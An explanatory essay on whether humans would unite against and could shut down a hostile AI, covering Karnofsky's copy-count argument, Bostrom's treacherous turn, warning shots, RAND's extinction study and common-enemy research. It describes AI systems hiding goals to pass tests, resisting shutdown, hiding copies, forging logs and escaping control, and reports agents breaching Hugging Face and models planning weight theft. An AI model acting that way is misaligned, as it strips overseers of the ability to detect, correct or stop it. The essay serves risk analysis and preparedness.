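# Whether humans would unite against a hostile AI, and whether they could stop it

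## The claim and the steps it depends on

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take power from humans and keep it. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried that machines might escape human control, and recent gains in what AI can do have revived the worry. A common reply is that people would join forces and shut down a powerful AI once they knew it was hostile. US President Donald Trump gave a short version of this reply when he said that we "always have something to stop them" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

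The reply assumes that a hostile AI exists. Whether one ever will is a separate dispute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for AI to escape control in a serious way: it must be capable enough to undermine human control, be inclined to use its capabilities that way, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, though it supports continued monitoring.

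### The case for a united response, and Karnofsky's case against

The strongest form of the claim is that humans would have both the motive and the means to stop a hostile AI. They would have the motive because a takeover would be bad for almost everyone, whereas civil wars and revolutions divide a population because some people expect to gain if the other side wins. A reader made this point in reply to an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The reader expected people to go from "not fighting" to "fighting" after seeing the signs of a takeover, because nearly all of them would have an incentive to coordinate against the AIs.

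The means to stop a hostile AI come from its dependence on machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. People command the armies and run nearly all of this infrastructure today, including the power stations that supply the electricity an AI cannot run without.

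That shows that humans could stop a hostile AI, but not yet that they would. The reader who expected people to start fighting did not consider that a strong objection to Karnofsky, given humanity's record on global problems. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay from a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, argues that optimists confuse what could happen with what they should expect by default. Its example is the hope that developers will "just stop" before their systems become too powerful to control. This is physically possible, but that tells us little about what developers will do. The same criticism applies to relying on human control of the power supply.

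Karnofsky's essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022) goes further and argues that humans might lose even if they did unite. He leaves aside why AIs would turn on people and asks what would happen if a great many did so together. Earlier writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had pictured a machine far cleverer than any human, able to hack software across the world and invent new weapons. Karnofsky thinks AIs could be dangerous even if each could do only what a capable person can do working remotely from a computer, because there would be so many of them.

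Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky uses another researcher's forecasting model and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. He estimates that training it would take about 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. If a developer used its training hardware to run copies, it could keep several hundred million of them working for a year. This is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

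The inputs are uncertain, as Karnofsky acknowledges, and his figure for the computing power needed to run a copy is a tenth of the model's central estimate. But the conclusion would hold even if that figure were far too low. If a copy needed a hundred times more computing power, there would still be more copies than the US has soldiers.

Karnofsky concedes that the threat of being unplugged would make things harder for hostile AIs. If everyone could see what they were doing, humans could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. So he expects the AIs to behave well until they have somewhere safe to operate. Human allies might rent servers and buy property for them, or the AIs might secretly use a company's machines while its records showed ordinary work. Governments might hesitate to attack these bases, much as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

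This argument also depends on the AIs cooperating with each other. The same reader asked why they would, when even a small difference in goals might divide them. Karnofsky replied that AIs seemed reasonably likely to share goals, or to cooperate more easily with each other than with humans, if developers built them all by very similar processes. His reply is a guess about systems nobody has built. Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs will act together needs support, as does the optimist's assumption that humans will.

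### Terms, and what counts as decisive

A misaligned AI is one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers and users intend. Most misalignment does not threaten anyone's survival. One example, from Bengio and colleagues, is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them. A hostile AI is a misaligned AI that acts against human interests and resists attempts to stop it. An AI can be hostile in this sense without hating humans. A rogue AI operates outside human control in ways that its developers or users did not intend, whether or not it is hostile.

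Loss of control is an event in which AI systems operate outside human control in unintended ways. Some definitions are narrower. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which would exclude a software agent that escapes a test environment and goes offline an hour later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. It includes both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it, but humanity would have an opponent to unite against only in the active cases.

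Compute means the specialised chips that AI systems run on, plus the electricity and buildings those chips need. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable hardware, so cutting the power to one building may not be enough to stop it.

Containment stops an AI from spreading or acting further, while eradication removes every working copy. Gruetzemacher's scheme puts containment first, so the AI may still exist after it is contained. He argues that if the authorities restore networks and data centres while a dormant copy survives, the danger may return at nearly its former size. They could instead leave the restrictions in place indefinitely, but he doubts that any society would do so unless the damage had come close to threatening its existence.

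Action against a hostile AI is decisive if it removes the AI's ability to do harm. Containment is decisive for as long as it holds. A mass protest or a fine might lead to decisive action, but is not decisive itself, because the AI keeps running in the meantime.

### Five steps

For humanity to unite and stop a hostile AI, five things have to go right:

1. People recognise the danger while they can still act on it.
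2. People and states take the same side.
3. They act together.
4. The means of shutdown work.
5. The AI's countermeasures fail.

"We would just shut it down" treats all of these steps as one. For instance, people might recognize the threat after a warning shot, an alarming but survivable incident, but they would still have to decide when to act. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* points out that the AI industry's published safety frameworks lack clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

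Even if a shutdown button works, people may not press it. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* illustrates this with the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but gave in to pressure and reinstated him within days. The essay argues that shareholders, staff and customers would put similar pressure on anyone who tried to switch off a valuable AI. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people accepted the dismissal while they presumed there was a good reason for it, and turned on the board when none emerged. On this view, switching off an AI would work if those responsible had "an actual reason to do it". The commenter may be right about the board, but outsiders would need to be able to see the reason for switching off an AI, and a hostile AI would have cause to hide it.

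Whether humans have a working way to stop the AI and whether the AI's countermeasures fail should also be listed separately. A procedure that reliably halts a malfunctioning system may not have been tested against an opponent that anticipates it. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, like the rules that suspend trading when a stock market falls. For adversaries, Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly harsh measures, each kept in force until someone has verified that the AI is contained.

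### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

If someone is 80% confident in each of the five steps and treats them as independent, they should be only about 33% confident that all five hold, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. To be 90% confident that all five hold, they would need to be almost 98% confident in each step.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a useful check on anyone who thinks the conclusion is likely because each step is. It's unreliable as a forecast because the steps are not independent. Their success depends largely on how capable the AI is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI is clumsy enough for every step to succeed, and a 20% chance that it is capable enough to defeat them all. Each step on its own then has an 80% chance of succeeding, and so does the whole chain.

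Dependence between the steps can also pull the total below 33%. Evidence clear enough to unite rival states may arrive only after the AI has spread, so that states would be likely to agree only once shutdown had become unlikely. RAND warns that containment may be ineffective if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The correct total is the product of each step's chance *given that the earlier steps succeeded*, and those chances are much harder to guess than a flat 80%.

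Humanity may also get more than one chance to stop a hostile AI. Three independent attempts, each with a 33% chance of success, would give about a 70% probability that at least one succeeds. But attempts against the same AI would not be independent, since an AI that survives the first may have learnt from it. And if humanity had to stop three hostile AIs in a row, with a 33% chance each time, the probability of stopping all three would be under 4%.

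Finally, unity may be unnecessary. A single developer that notices the problem early and controls all the relevant machines can act alone, without a treaty or public alarm. The steps about taking sides and acting together then no longer apply. If each of the three remaining steps has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. OpenAI has tried to prepare for such a response since its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Axios, an automated monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this is the company's assessment of its own system in hindsight.

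### Where the AI runs, what it owns and how capable it is

A shutdown might be routine in one situation and close to hopeless in another, so a forecast means little until it specifies the situation.

An AI is easiest for humans to stop if it runs only in its developer's data centres, because the developer knows where the machines are and has the authority to turn them off. But a commercial model may run in more places than its developer can readily list. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* points out that Microsoft ran its own services on OpenAI's GPT-4, and that both companies probably had experimental copies that nobody had systematically catalogued.

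Once copies have spread to other machines, whether the AI copied its own weights, a thief took them or the developer published them, many owners in several countries may have to act to stop the AI. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape in which a capable AI still depends on identifiable computers and networks, before it has set up backups. He contrasts this with a swarm of less capable agents that copy themselves across cloud services and consumer devices. The swarm is hard to eradicate even though each agent is unsophisticated.

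The AI may also have human allies, income or physical assets. Uniting people against it is then a separate problem, because some people are on its side. An example is Gruetzemacher's worst case, in which a capable AI is deeply embedded in infrastructure, has prepared for attempts at containment and may control money or property. An AI could gain some of these advantages without leaving its developer's data centres, so the situations can overlap.

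Whether humans could stop a hostile AI is a separate question from whether they would unite against it. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a model of roughly human ability that flees its developer because it thinks designing its own successor, which might not share its goals, is too risky. The developers notice, and several employees tell the public. Humans could plausibly compete with such a model. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might escape notice. Gruetzemacher disputes the common assumption that resisting one would be futile. He argues that no intelligence can get around physical and mathematical limits, so engineers could build defences based on them, such as physical shutdown controls for power infrastructure that only humans can operate. However, these defences are proposed investments, and most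 would have to be in place before the AI existed.

The phrase "roughly human ability" can also make the opponent sound weaker than it is, because it describes a single copy. By Karnofsky's figures, there could be several hundred million copies.

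## Whether people would recognise the danger in time

People can unite against a hostile AI only if they know there is one. Many dangers are hard to see because they are new or build up slowly. A hostile AI may also be hiding, because it expects people to shut it down once they learn what it is trying to do.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom called this pattern the "treacherous turn". As Bostrom describes it in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. The reasoning goes like this:

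1. The AI has goals that its developers would object to if they knew about them.
2. It understands that they can shut it down or retrain it, and that either would stop it from achieving those goals.
3. Open resistance would fail while it is weak, so it gets more of what it wants by cooperating.
4. The developers take its good behaviour as evidence of safety and give it more computing power and access.
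5. Eventually it can resist shutdown or take what it wants by force. Cooperation no longer pays, so it stops cooperating.

*Treacherous Turn*, a short explainer on the Alignment Forum, lists resisting shutdown and taking things by force as separate abilities, which an AI might acquire at different times. Suppose an AI could hide copies of itself long before it could overpower anyone. If it stopped pretending to be friendly as soon as it could hide those copies, people would know it was hostile while they might still be able to defeat it.

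Bostrom illustrates the fourth step with a story. A driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame poor judgement by the AIs, engineers build smarter ones, and accidents fall. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. This is true of every system they have seen, but the trend reverses once an AI is clever enough to plan around its testers. A research group then tests a far more capable AI in an isolated environment, gets excellent results and lets it out. Anyone who objects has to argue against a history of false alarms, a real safety trend, a large industry and a clean test report.

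Some versions would be even harder to catch. An AI might accept its own shutdown if it expected the developers to build a successor with similar goals. Bostrom suggests that it might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers who studied the failure would put more trust in the next system. An AI might also begin without any deception, in which case an early inspection would find no hidden plan. For example, an AI told to make its sponsor happy might give good service while it knew no other method, then work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job better.

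So good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about any AI that is capable of the second and third steps. If a hostile AI would pass every test, a thousand passes are little better than a hundred as evidence that an AI is safe. But the argument doesn't establish how many hostile AIs would be this patient. A patient AI has to care about distant outcomes, pretend consistently in every situation and judge correctly when to stop pretending.

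### Yudkowsky and Soares's case against waiting for a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, think that people should not count on a warning shot. They set out the case in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has three main premises:

- A superintelligence gives no warning shot, because an AI able to kill everyone would not make the clumsy mistake that lets people stop it at the last moment.
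- Any disaster that people survive will therefore come from a much weaker AI, and people will probably blame something other than the race to build superintelligence.
- Misbehaviour gets worse in small steps, and familiar misbehaviour stops being news. They call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.

They conclude that governments should act on the signs they already have. They also think a shock mostly helps people who already have a plan, citing the responses to September 11 and COVID-19.

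The premise about superintelligence is close to true by definition if the word includes skill at strategy. Recognising the danger in time depends on whether less capable hostile systems come first and reveal their hostility. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the danger will grow in proportion to ability. They point out that primates a tenth of the way to being hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. The analogy shows that a sudden jump is possible, but it is not evidence that one will happen with AI.

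There is reason to expect some hostile AIs to act too early. A weaker system might misjudge its chances. A competent one might act early on purpose, because developers keep retraining and replacing their models. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of succeeding now and would have a 60% chance next year, but has only a 10% chance of lasting until then with its goals intact. Waiting gives it a 6% chance overall, so it does better to act now. AI systems have already done conspicuous harm while their developer could still stop them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

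Copies might also fail to coordinate. If 300 million copies of one AI, a number in line with Karnofsky's estimate, were hiding the same plan, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of revealing it, about 300 would do so in a year. A copy might also betray the others in exchange for favourable treatment. However, copies of one model are likely to make the same choices in the same circumstances, so their lapses would not be independent, and perhaps none would reveal the plan. If a few did, their developer might think they were malfunctioning.

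The premise about blame is a prediction about politics. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. AI companies might respond that malicious users were the real danger, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say a smarter AI would have seen through the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this may be too cynical, and that politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. They think that would happen only if people were already worried about superintelligence.

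There is better evidence for the premise about familiarity. *Can we just pull the plug?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, recounts how AI companies saw their models plan to steal their own weights and found reasons to dismiss each case, saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Some of these dismissals may have been correct, since a contrived test is weak evidence of what a model would do elsewhere. But developers will be able to use the same excuses for more capable models, and repeated use will make the excuses easier to accept.

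Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a warning is of little use to engineers who can't find what caused the problem. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced it to a probable wiring fault and rebuilt the spacecraft. AI companies retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without knowing what produced it. Not knowing the cause is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a safe successor, but it matters less for shutting down a hostile AI, since people can switch off a machine without knowing why it went wrong.

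### Whether a takeover would need visible preparation

Even a patient AI might have to do things in the physical world that people would notice. The most detailed study of this is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. As Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation did not count unless every human died.

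They examined three routes:

- Nuclear war. There are more than 12,000 warheads, and the team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with them. People are too numerous and too widely spread, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.
- Engineered pathogens. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the team could not tell whether extinction was likely by this route and could not rule it out.
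- Deliberate heating of the planet. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, though they found it unclear how an AI would bring it about.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. The team concluded that extinction could not happen by accident and would be immensely difficult to bring about on purpose.

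Making hundreds of megatons of gas takes factories, raw materials and years of work, and to survive without people, an AI would need robots and power stations that nobody has built yet. This supports the view that people would have time to notice. Some monitoring would work even if nobody suspected an AI. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance and limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, and an inspector who finds an illegal chemical plant can close it without knowing who ordered it.

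But the study is about extinction, which is much harder to achieve than a takeover. A pathogen that left 800,000 survivors would not cause extinction, but those survivors would be in no position to switch off an AI. An AI could also take power first and make the visible preparations for extinction later. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, mainly objects that an AI in permanent control would be in no hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons for an invented reason. The difficulty of extinction is therefore only indirect evidence about takeover. It would help people if an AI had to prepare conspicuously *before* it was secure, but the RAND team did not study whether it would have to. They also listed concealment among the things an AI would need, so they did not assume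 that people would see the preparations.

### What exposure and silence would each reveal

The disagreement so far is about whether hostile AIs would be clumsy or patient. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much people could learn from what they see. Suppose 70% of hostile AIs are clumsy and 30% are patient, and that 60% of the clumsy ones reveal themselves early but only 5% of the patient ones do.

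Out of 1,000 hostile AIs, 700 would be clumsy and 300 would be patient. Early on, 420 of the clumsy ones and 15 of the patient ones would reveal themselves. So if people expose a hostile AI early, the chance that it is clumsy is 420 out of 435, or about 97%. The other 280 clumsy and 285 patient AIs would stay hidden. If a hostile AI exists and has stayed hidden, the chance that it is patient is therefore about 50%, up from 30% at the start.

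The share of exposed AIs that are clumsy doesn't depend much on the starting mix of clumsy and patient ones. If only 30% of hostile AIs were clumsy and the rest were patient, about 84% of the exposed ones would still be clumsy.

Nobody would know beforehand whether a hostile AI existed. Suppose people put the chance at 20%, made up of 14% for a clumsy one and 6% for a patient one. If the early period passes and they have seen nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 12%. The chance of a clumsy one drops to about 6%, but the chance of a patient one stays at about 6%, so seeing nothing is almost no reassurance about the kind that is hardest to stop.

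Optimists are right, then, that visible hostility would come mostly from systems that people could probably stop. They can also argue that there may be many hostile AIs. If there were five, each with the same independent chance of being exposed, the chance of catching at least one early would be about 94%. Catching one could lead people to look for the others. But Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the AIs people catch would be a poor guide to those they miss. A government that had shut down several clumsy AIs might conclude that hostile AIs are easy to shut down, much as the public in Bostrom's story comes to believe that smarter machines are safer.

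### The dispute over fire alarms

People can see a sign of danger and still fail to act because each is waiting for someone else to react first. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that people would behave this way as the world approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at intellectual work in general.

Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm while checking the others,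 who are also acting calm.

He thinks a fire alarm works by breaking this deadlock. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the alarm, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. People can then leave without embarrassment. He argues that AI will produce only signs like the smoke, which people can explain away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could say that chess was easier than they had thought, and someone will always be able to say the same of the next achievement.

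Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion can't serve as the alarm either, because experts are often surprised by their own work. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A second group, asked about every *occupation* instead, gave even odds within 121 years. One commenter thought the gap arose because the questionnaire had first asked the second group about a series of particular jobs. Even so, a forecast that shifts by 77 years depending on how the question is asked is a poor basis for declaring an emergency.

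Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputed this account of how fire alarms work. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm added. A person alone still gets up to investigate, while a person surrounded by calm actors still stays put. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and moved when someone in a vest told them to leave. She suspects that real alarms work mainly by waking people up, by being unbearably loud, or because an authority has decided that everyone must leave.

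Grace agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she thinks it slows them down without paralysing them. Concern about the ozone layer began with small groups of scientists, and a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences helped bring about bans on the chemicals responsible. Concern about genetic engineering also spread from a few researchers, despite opposition from their colleagues. Neither case had a single moment when everyone agreed it was time to act. Even Hiroshima was not such a moment, since Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the US bombed Nagasaki.

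Both writers accept that no natural event is likely to settle the matter for everyone, but they disagree about how bad that is. Grace's examples show that societies can act on ambiguous evidence, but those societies had years to argue, and they were studying the atmosphere, which, unlike a hostile AI, could not deliberately evade measurement. The gradual process she describes could work well for AI policy in general. It would help much less against a single patient AI if the first clear sign came only a few hours before the last chance to act.

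Events since then fit parts of both essays. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI researchers said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." As Grace would expect, warnings like this had reached the mainstream without any single event settling the argument. But Yudkowsky's worry still stands, because an official who hears that there is a non-zero chance of extinction within ten years still doesn't know when to act or which machine to switch off.

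Grace's most useful point may be that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone must then do. Because they decide before there is a fire, they can choose a cautious rule without looking frightened. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said that people respond to alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. A government could prepare for a hostile AI in the same way, by agreeing on a trigger and rehearsing the response, though it would still have to decide what evidence should count.

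### What would persuade a sceptical official

If a developer told a minister that one of its models was hostile and had to be shut down that night, along with the services that hospitals and banks run on it, the minister would want to see evidence. The developer's competitors, customers and perhaps the AI itself might dispute that evidence.

The first evidence would probably come from logs, which can record the commands the AI ran, the machines it contacted and what it wrote while working out what to do. Investigators could use them to establish what happened more easily than why. An unauthorised connection, for example, might be the start of an escape, a badly configured test or a human intruder using the AI's account. An AI with enough access could also delete or forge records, so logs are much more convincing if someone outside the company holds copies that neither the AI nor the company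 can change.

An AI's confession would make headlines but might prove very little, because chatbots can write threatening speeches on request. Yudkowsky and Soares list "maybe they were just roleplaying" among the standard excuses for alarming behaviour. A confession becomes strong evidence when investigators can verify something in it. If the AI says it has hidden a copy of itself on a particular rented server, and investigators find the copy there, it no longer matters much whether the AI was roleplaying.

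Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model for signs that it is planning to deceive people. In principle this gets around the treacherous turn, because it does not rely on the AI's behaviour. An AI might find it very hard to disguise every internal trace of a takeover plan. But the minister would have to trust specialists who may disagree about what a pattern means. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can yet analyse in detail why a model misbehaves, because developers grow AIs through training rather than designing them part by part. Signs of planned deception would be more persuasive if researchers used them to predict something that the AI then did. If researchers found no such signs, they might have looked for the wrong thing.

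Physical damage, such as a wrecked power station, would convince a minister that something terrible had happened, and nobody could dismiss it as role-play. People would then argue about who or what had caused it. A foreign state, a criminal group or an accident might look more likely than an AI acting for itself, and a capable AI could plant evidence that pointed to one of them. Physical damage is also the evidence that people would least want to wait for, because the AI may have spread by then.

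A minister would probably have the best chance of recognising the danger correctly and early by combining weaker pieces of evidence. For example, independently held logs might lead investigators to a hidden copy of the AI before it has done any harm. A government could write that combination into its emergency rules beforehand. It would have to accept some false alarms, because a rule strict enough to avoid them all would also give a patient AI more time.

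## Whether a common enemy unites people

Even if people recognise the danger, they still have to take the same side, which many expect to be the easy part. US President Ronald Reagan told the United Nations General Assembly in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. His reasoning could extend to a hostile AI, which would be about as alien as anything humans could build.

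### The common-enemy effect

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued early in the twentieth century that conflict with outsiders draws the members of a group together. In 1956 the American sociologist Lewis Coser added two conditions. The members must already think their group is worth preserving, and must believe the outsiders threaten all of them, not just some. Otherwise the conflict may split the group.

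In *Common-Enemy Effects* (2021), the economist Kris De Jaegher reviews later work from several disciplines. The paper defines the effect broadly as people cooperating more when they face a common enemy, which may be a person, a group or nature. One explanation from game theory is that a threat makes each person's effort matter more.

Suppose raiders threaten two villages. A successful raid costs each village 100 coins, and a village that defends spends 30. The table gives made-up chances that the raid succeeds.

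| Raiders | Neither village defends | One defends | Both defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Strong | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Overwhelming | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Against weak raiders, a village that defends lowers the chance of a successful raid by 10 percentage points. That saves it 10 coins on average, less than the 30 coins it costs to defend. Against strong raiders, defending saves it 40 coins, so both villages defend, which is the common-enemy effect. Against overwhelming raiders, a village that defends alone achieves nothing, and one that joins its neighbour's defence saves only 10 coins, so both give up.

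In more elaborate models, a threat can also weaken cooperation. *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) found that harsher conditions can discourage cooperation when it requires little sacrifice and each defender's effort depends heavily on the others'. *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023) modelled an enemy that attacks the links between people. Such an enemy can give people a reason to build a better network, but it can also make the network fall apart.

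Yudkowsky and Soares write on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that humanity has essentially already lost once a rogue superintelligence exists. They want to persuade people to act before then. But people who still believed this after one appeared might see little point in fighting, and might try to make terms with it instead.

It also matters whether the enemy can choose its targets. *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2014) compares a natural threat with an intelligent attacker. If everyone can see who has prepared a defence, an intelligent attacker can target those who haven't. This makes joint defence more likely in some versions of the model but not in others. Where it does, the attacker has a reason to make its attacks look like random accidents, so that nobody feels singled out.

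The evidence from real groups is mixed. *Conflict and Cohesion* (Stein, 1976) reviewed studies from sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science, and concluded that outside conflict does not always make a group more cohesive. The effect is most plausible when people see the threat as shared, already have some ties to each other and think that a joint defence could work.

Some experiments suggest that a common enemy can weaken even deep divisions. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes studies in which people had to remember who had said what. They made fewer mistakes based on the speakers' skin colour or gender when the speakers were discussing a common enemy, which suggests they paid less attention to those categories. The researchers found a similar effect among Jewish and Arab Israelis. But paying less attention to someone's ethnicity for a few minutes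 requires no sacrifice, while shutting down an AI might mean giving up income, military power or medical care.

*The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), a review of the sociological research, reports that conflict encourages people both to sacrifice themselves for their group and to stereotype outsiders. In a crisis, people might treat anyone who doubted that the AI was hostile as a collaborator. This would make it harder to disagree honestly about the evidence, just when officials needed such disagreement.

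### Robbers Cave

The best-known experiment on how hostile groups come together took place in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team set out to create a conflict between two groups of boys and then end it. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes how they did so.

The researchers chose boys who were strangers to each other and came from similar, stable homes in one city, so that differences in background could not explain any hostility. The staff split the boys into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept them apart until each had its own leaders and customs. Then they set the groups against each other in contests that only one side could win. The boys traded insults and raided each other, and the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag.

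The staff first tried to reduce the hostility by bringing the groups together for meals, films and firecrackers. All seven attempts failed, and some of the meals ended in food fights. Next the staff gave the boys problems that neither group could solve alone. They secretly cut off the camp's drinking water by closing a valve and piling boulders on it, then let both groups get thirsty. Later they made one of the two trucks seem too unreliable for a trip to Arkansas, and the boys decided to share the other. By the end, most of the boys wanted to go home on the same bus. The Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for everyone.

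None of this tested whether a common enemy unites people. Sherif's team had used a common enemy to bring boys together in a 1949 study and thought it worked. Sherif and colleagues explain that they decided against using one at Robbers Cave because it implies conflict on a larger scale. Thirst was the closest thing the Rattlers and Eagles had to a common enemy.

The result is still relevant, since switching off a hostile AI could be a problem that no country can solve alone. *Research on Intergroup Relations*, a later summary by Sherif and Sherif, stresses that it took a series of shared problems, rather than just one, to end the hostility. Before then, when a boy went on a peace mission by himself, the other group threw him out and his own regarded him as something of a traitor. An AI emergency might be over before rival states had time for a series of joint projects. However, the boys tended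 to cooperate on a shared problem even while they disliked each other. Two governments could likewise agree to shut down the same AI while remaining enemies.

The psychologist Gina Perry later interviewed some of the boys and staff from Sherif's camps. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) argues that the adults intervened heavily. They supplied the matches for the flag burning, inflated scores to keep the rivalry going, and let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared the Eagles would go home if they lost. They also ignored bullying.

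A similar study in 1953 had failed. The boys had made friends before the staff separated them, and they blamed the staff for the unfair contests. When a winning team congratulated the losers, a counsellor called them "soft". Some staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. Sherif abandoned the study and then suppressed it, according to Australian Book Review's review of Perry's book on the camps.

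Perry's account seriously weakens the experiment as evidence that groups turn on each other naturally. The 1953 boys are mildly encouraging for optimists, since they stayed friendly under pressure and worked out who was manipulating them. Her account does less to weaken the finding about shared problems, although the staff engineered those problems too, and the boys may just have been relieved that the contests were over. Sherif and Sherif say that other researchers confirmed the main conclusions with adults in industry, but those conclusions may not apply to nuclear powers.

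### Smallpox eradication

States have sometimes worked together against a shared threat while remaining enemies. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox, a disease that killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The WHO stepped up the campaign in 1967 under an American epidemiologist, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States contributed money and specialists, while the two countries backed opposite sides in the Vietnam War. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977.

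Smallpox was in some ways an ideal enemy for countries to fight together. It could not bribe anyone, no industry depended on it, and a country that vaccinated its own people benefited whatever its rivals did. The eradication campaign also had years to recover from mistakes. People fighting a hostile AI might have none of these advantages.

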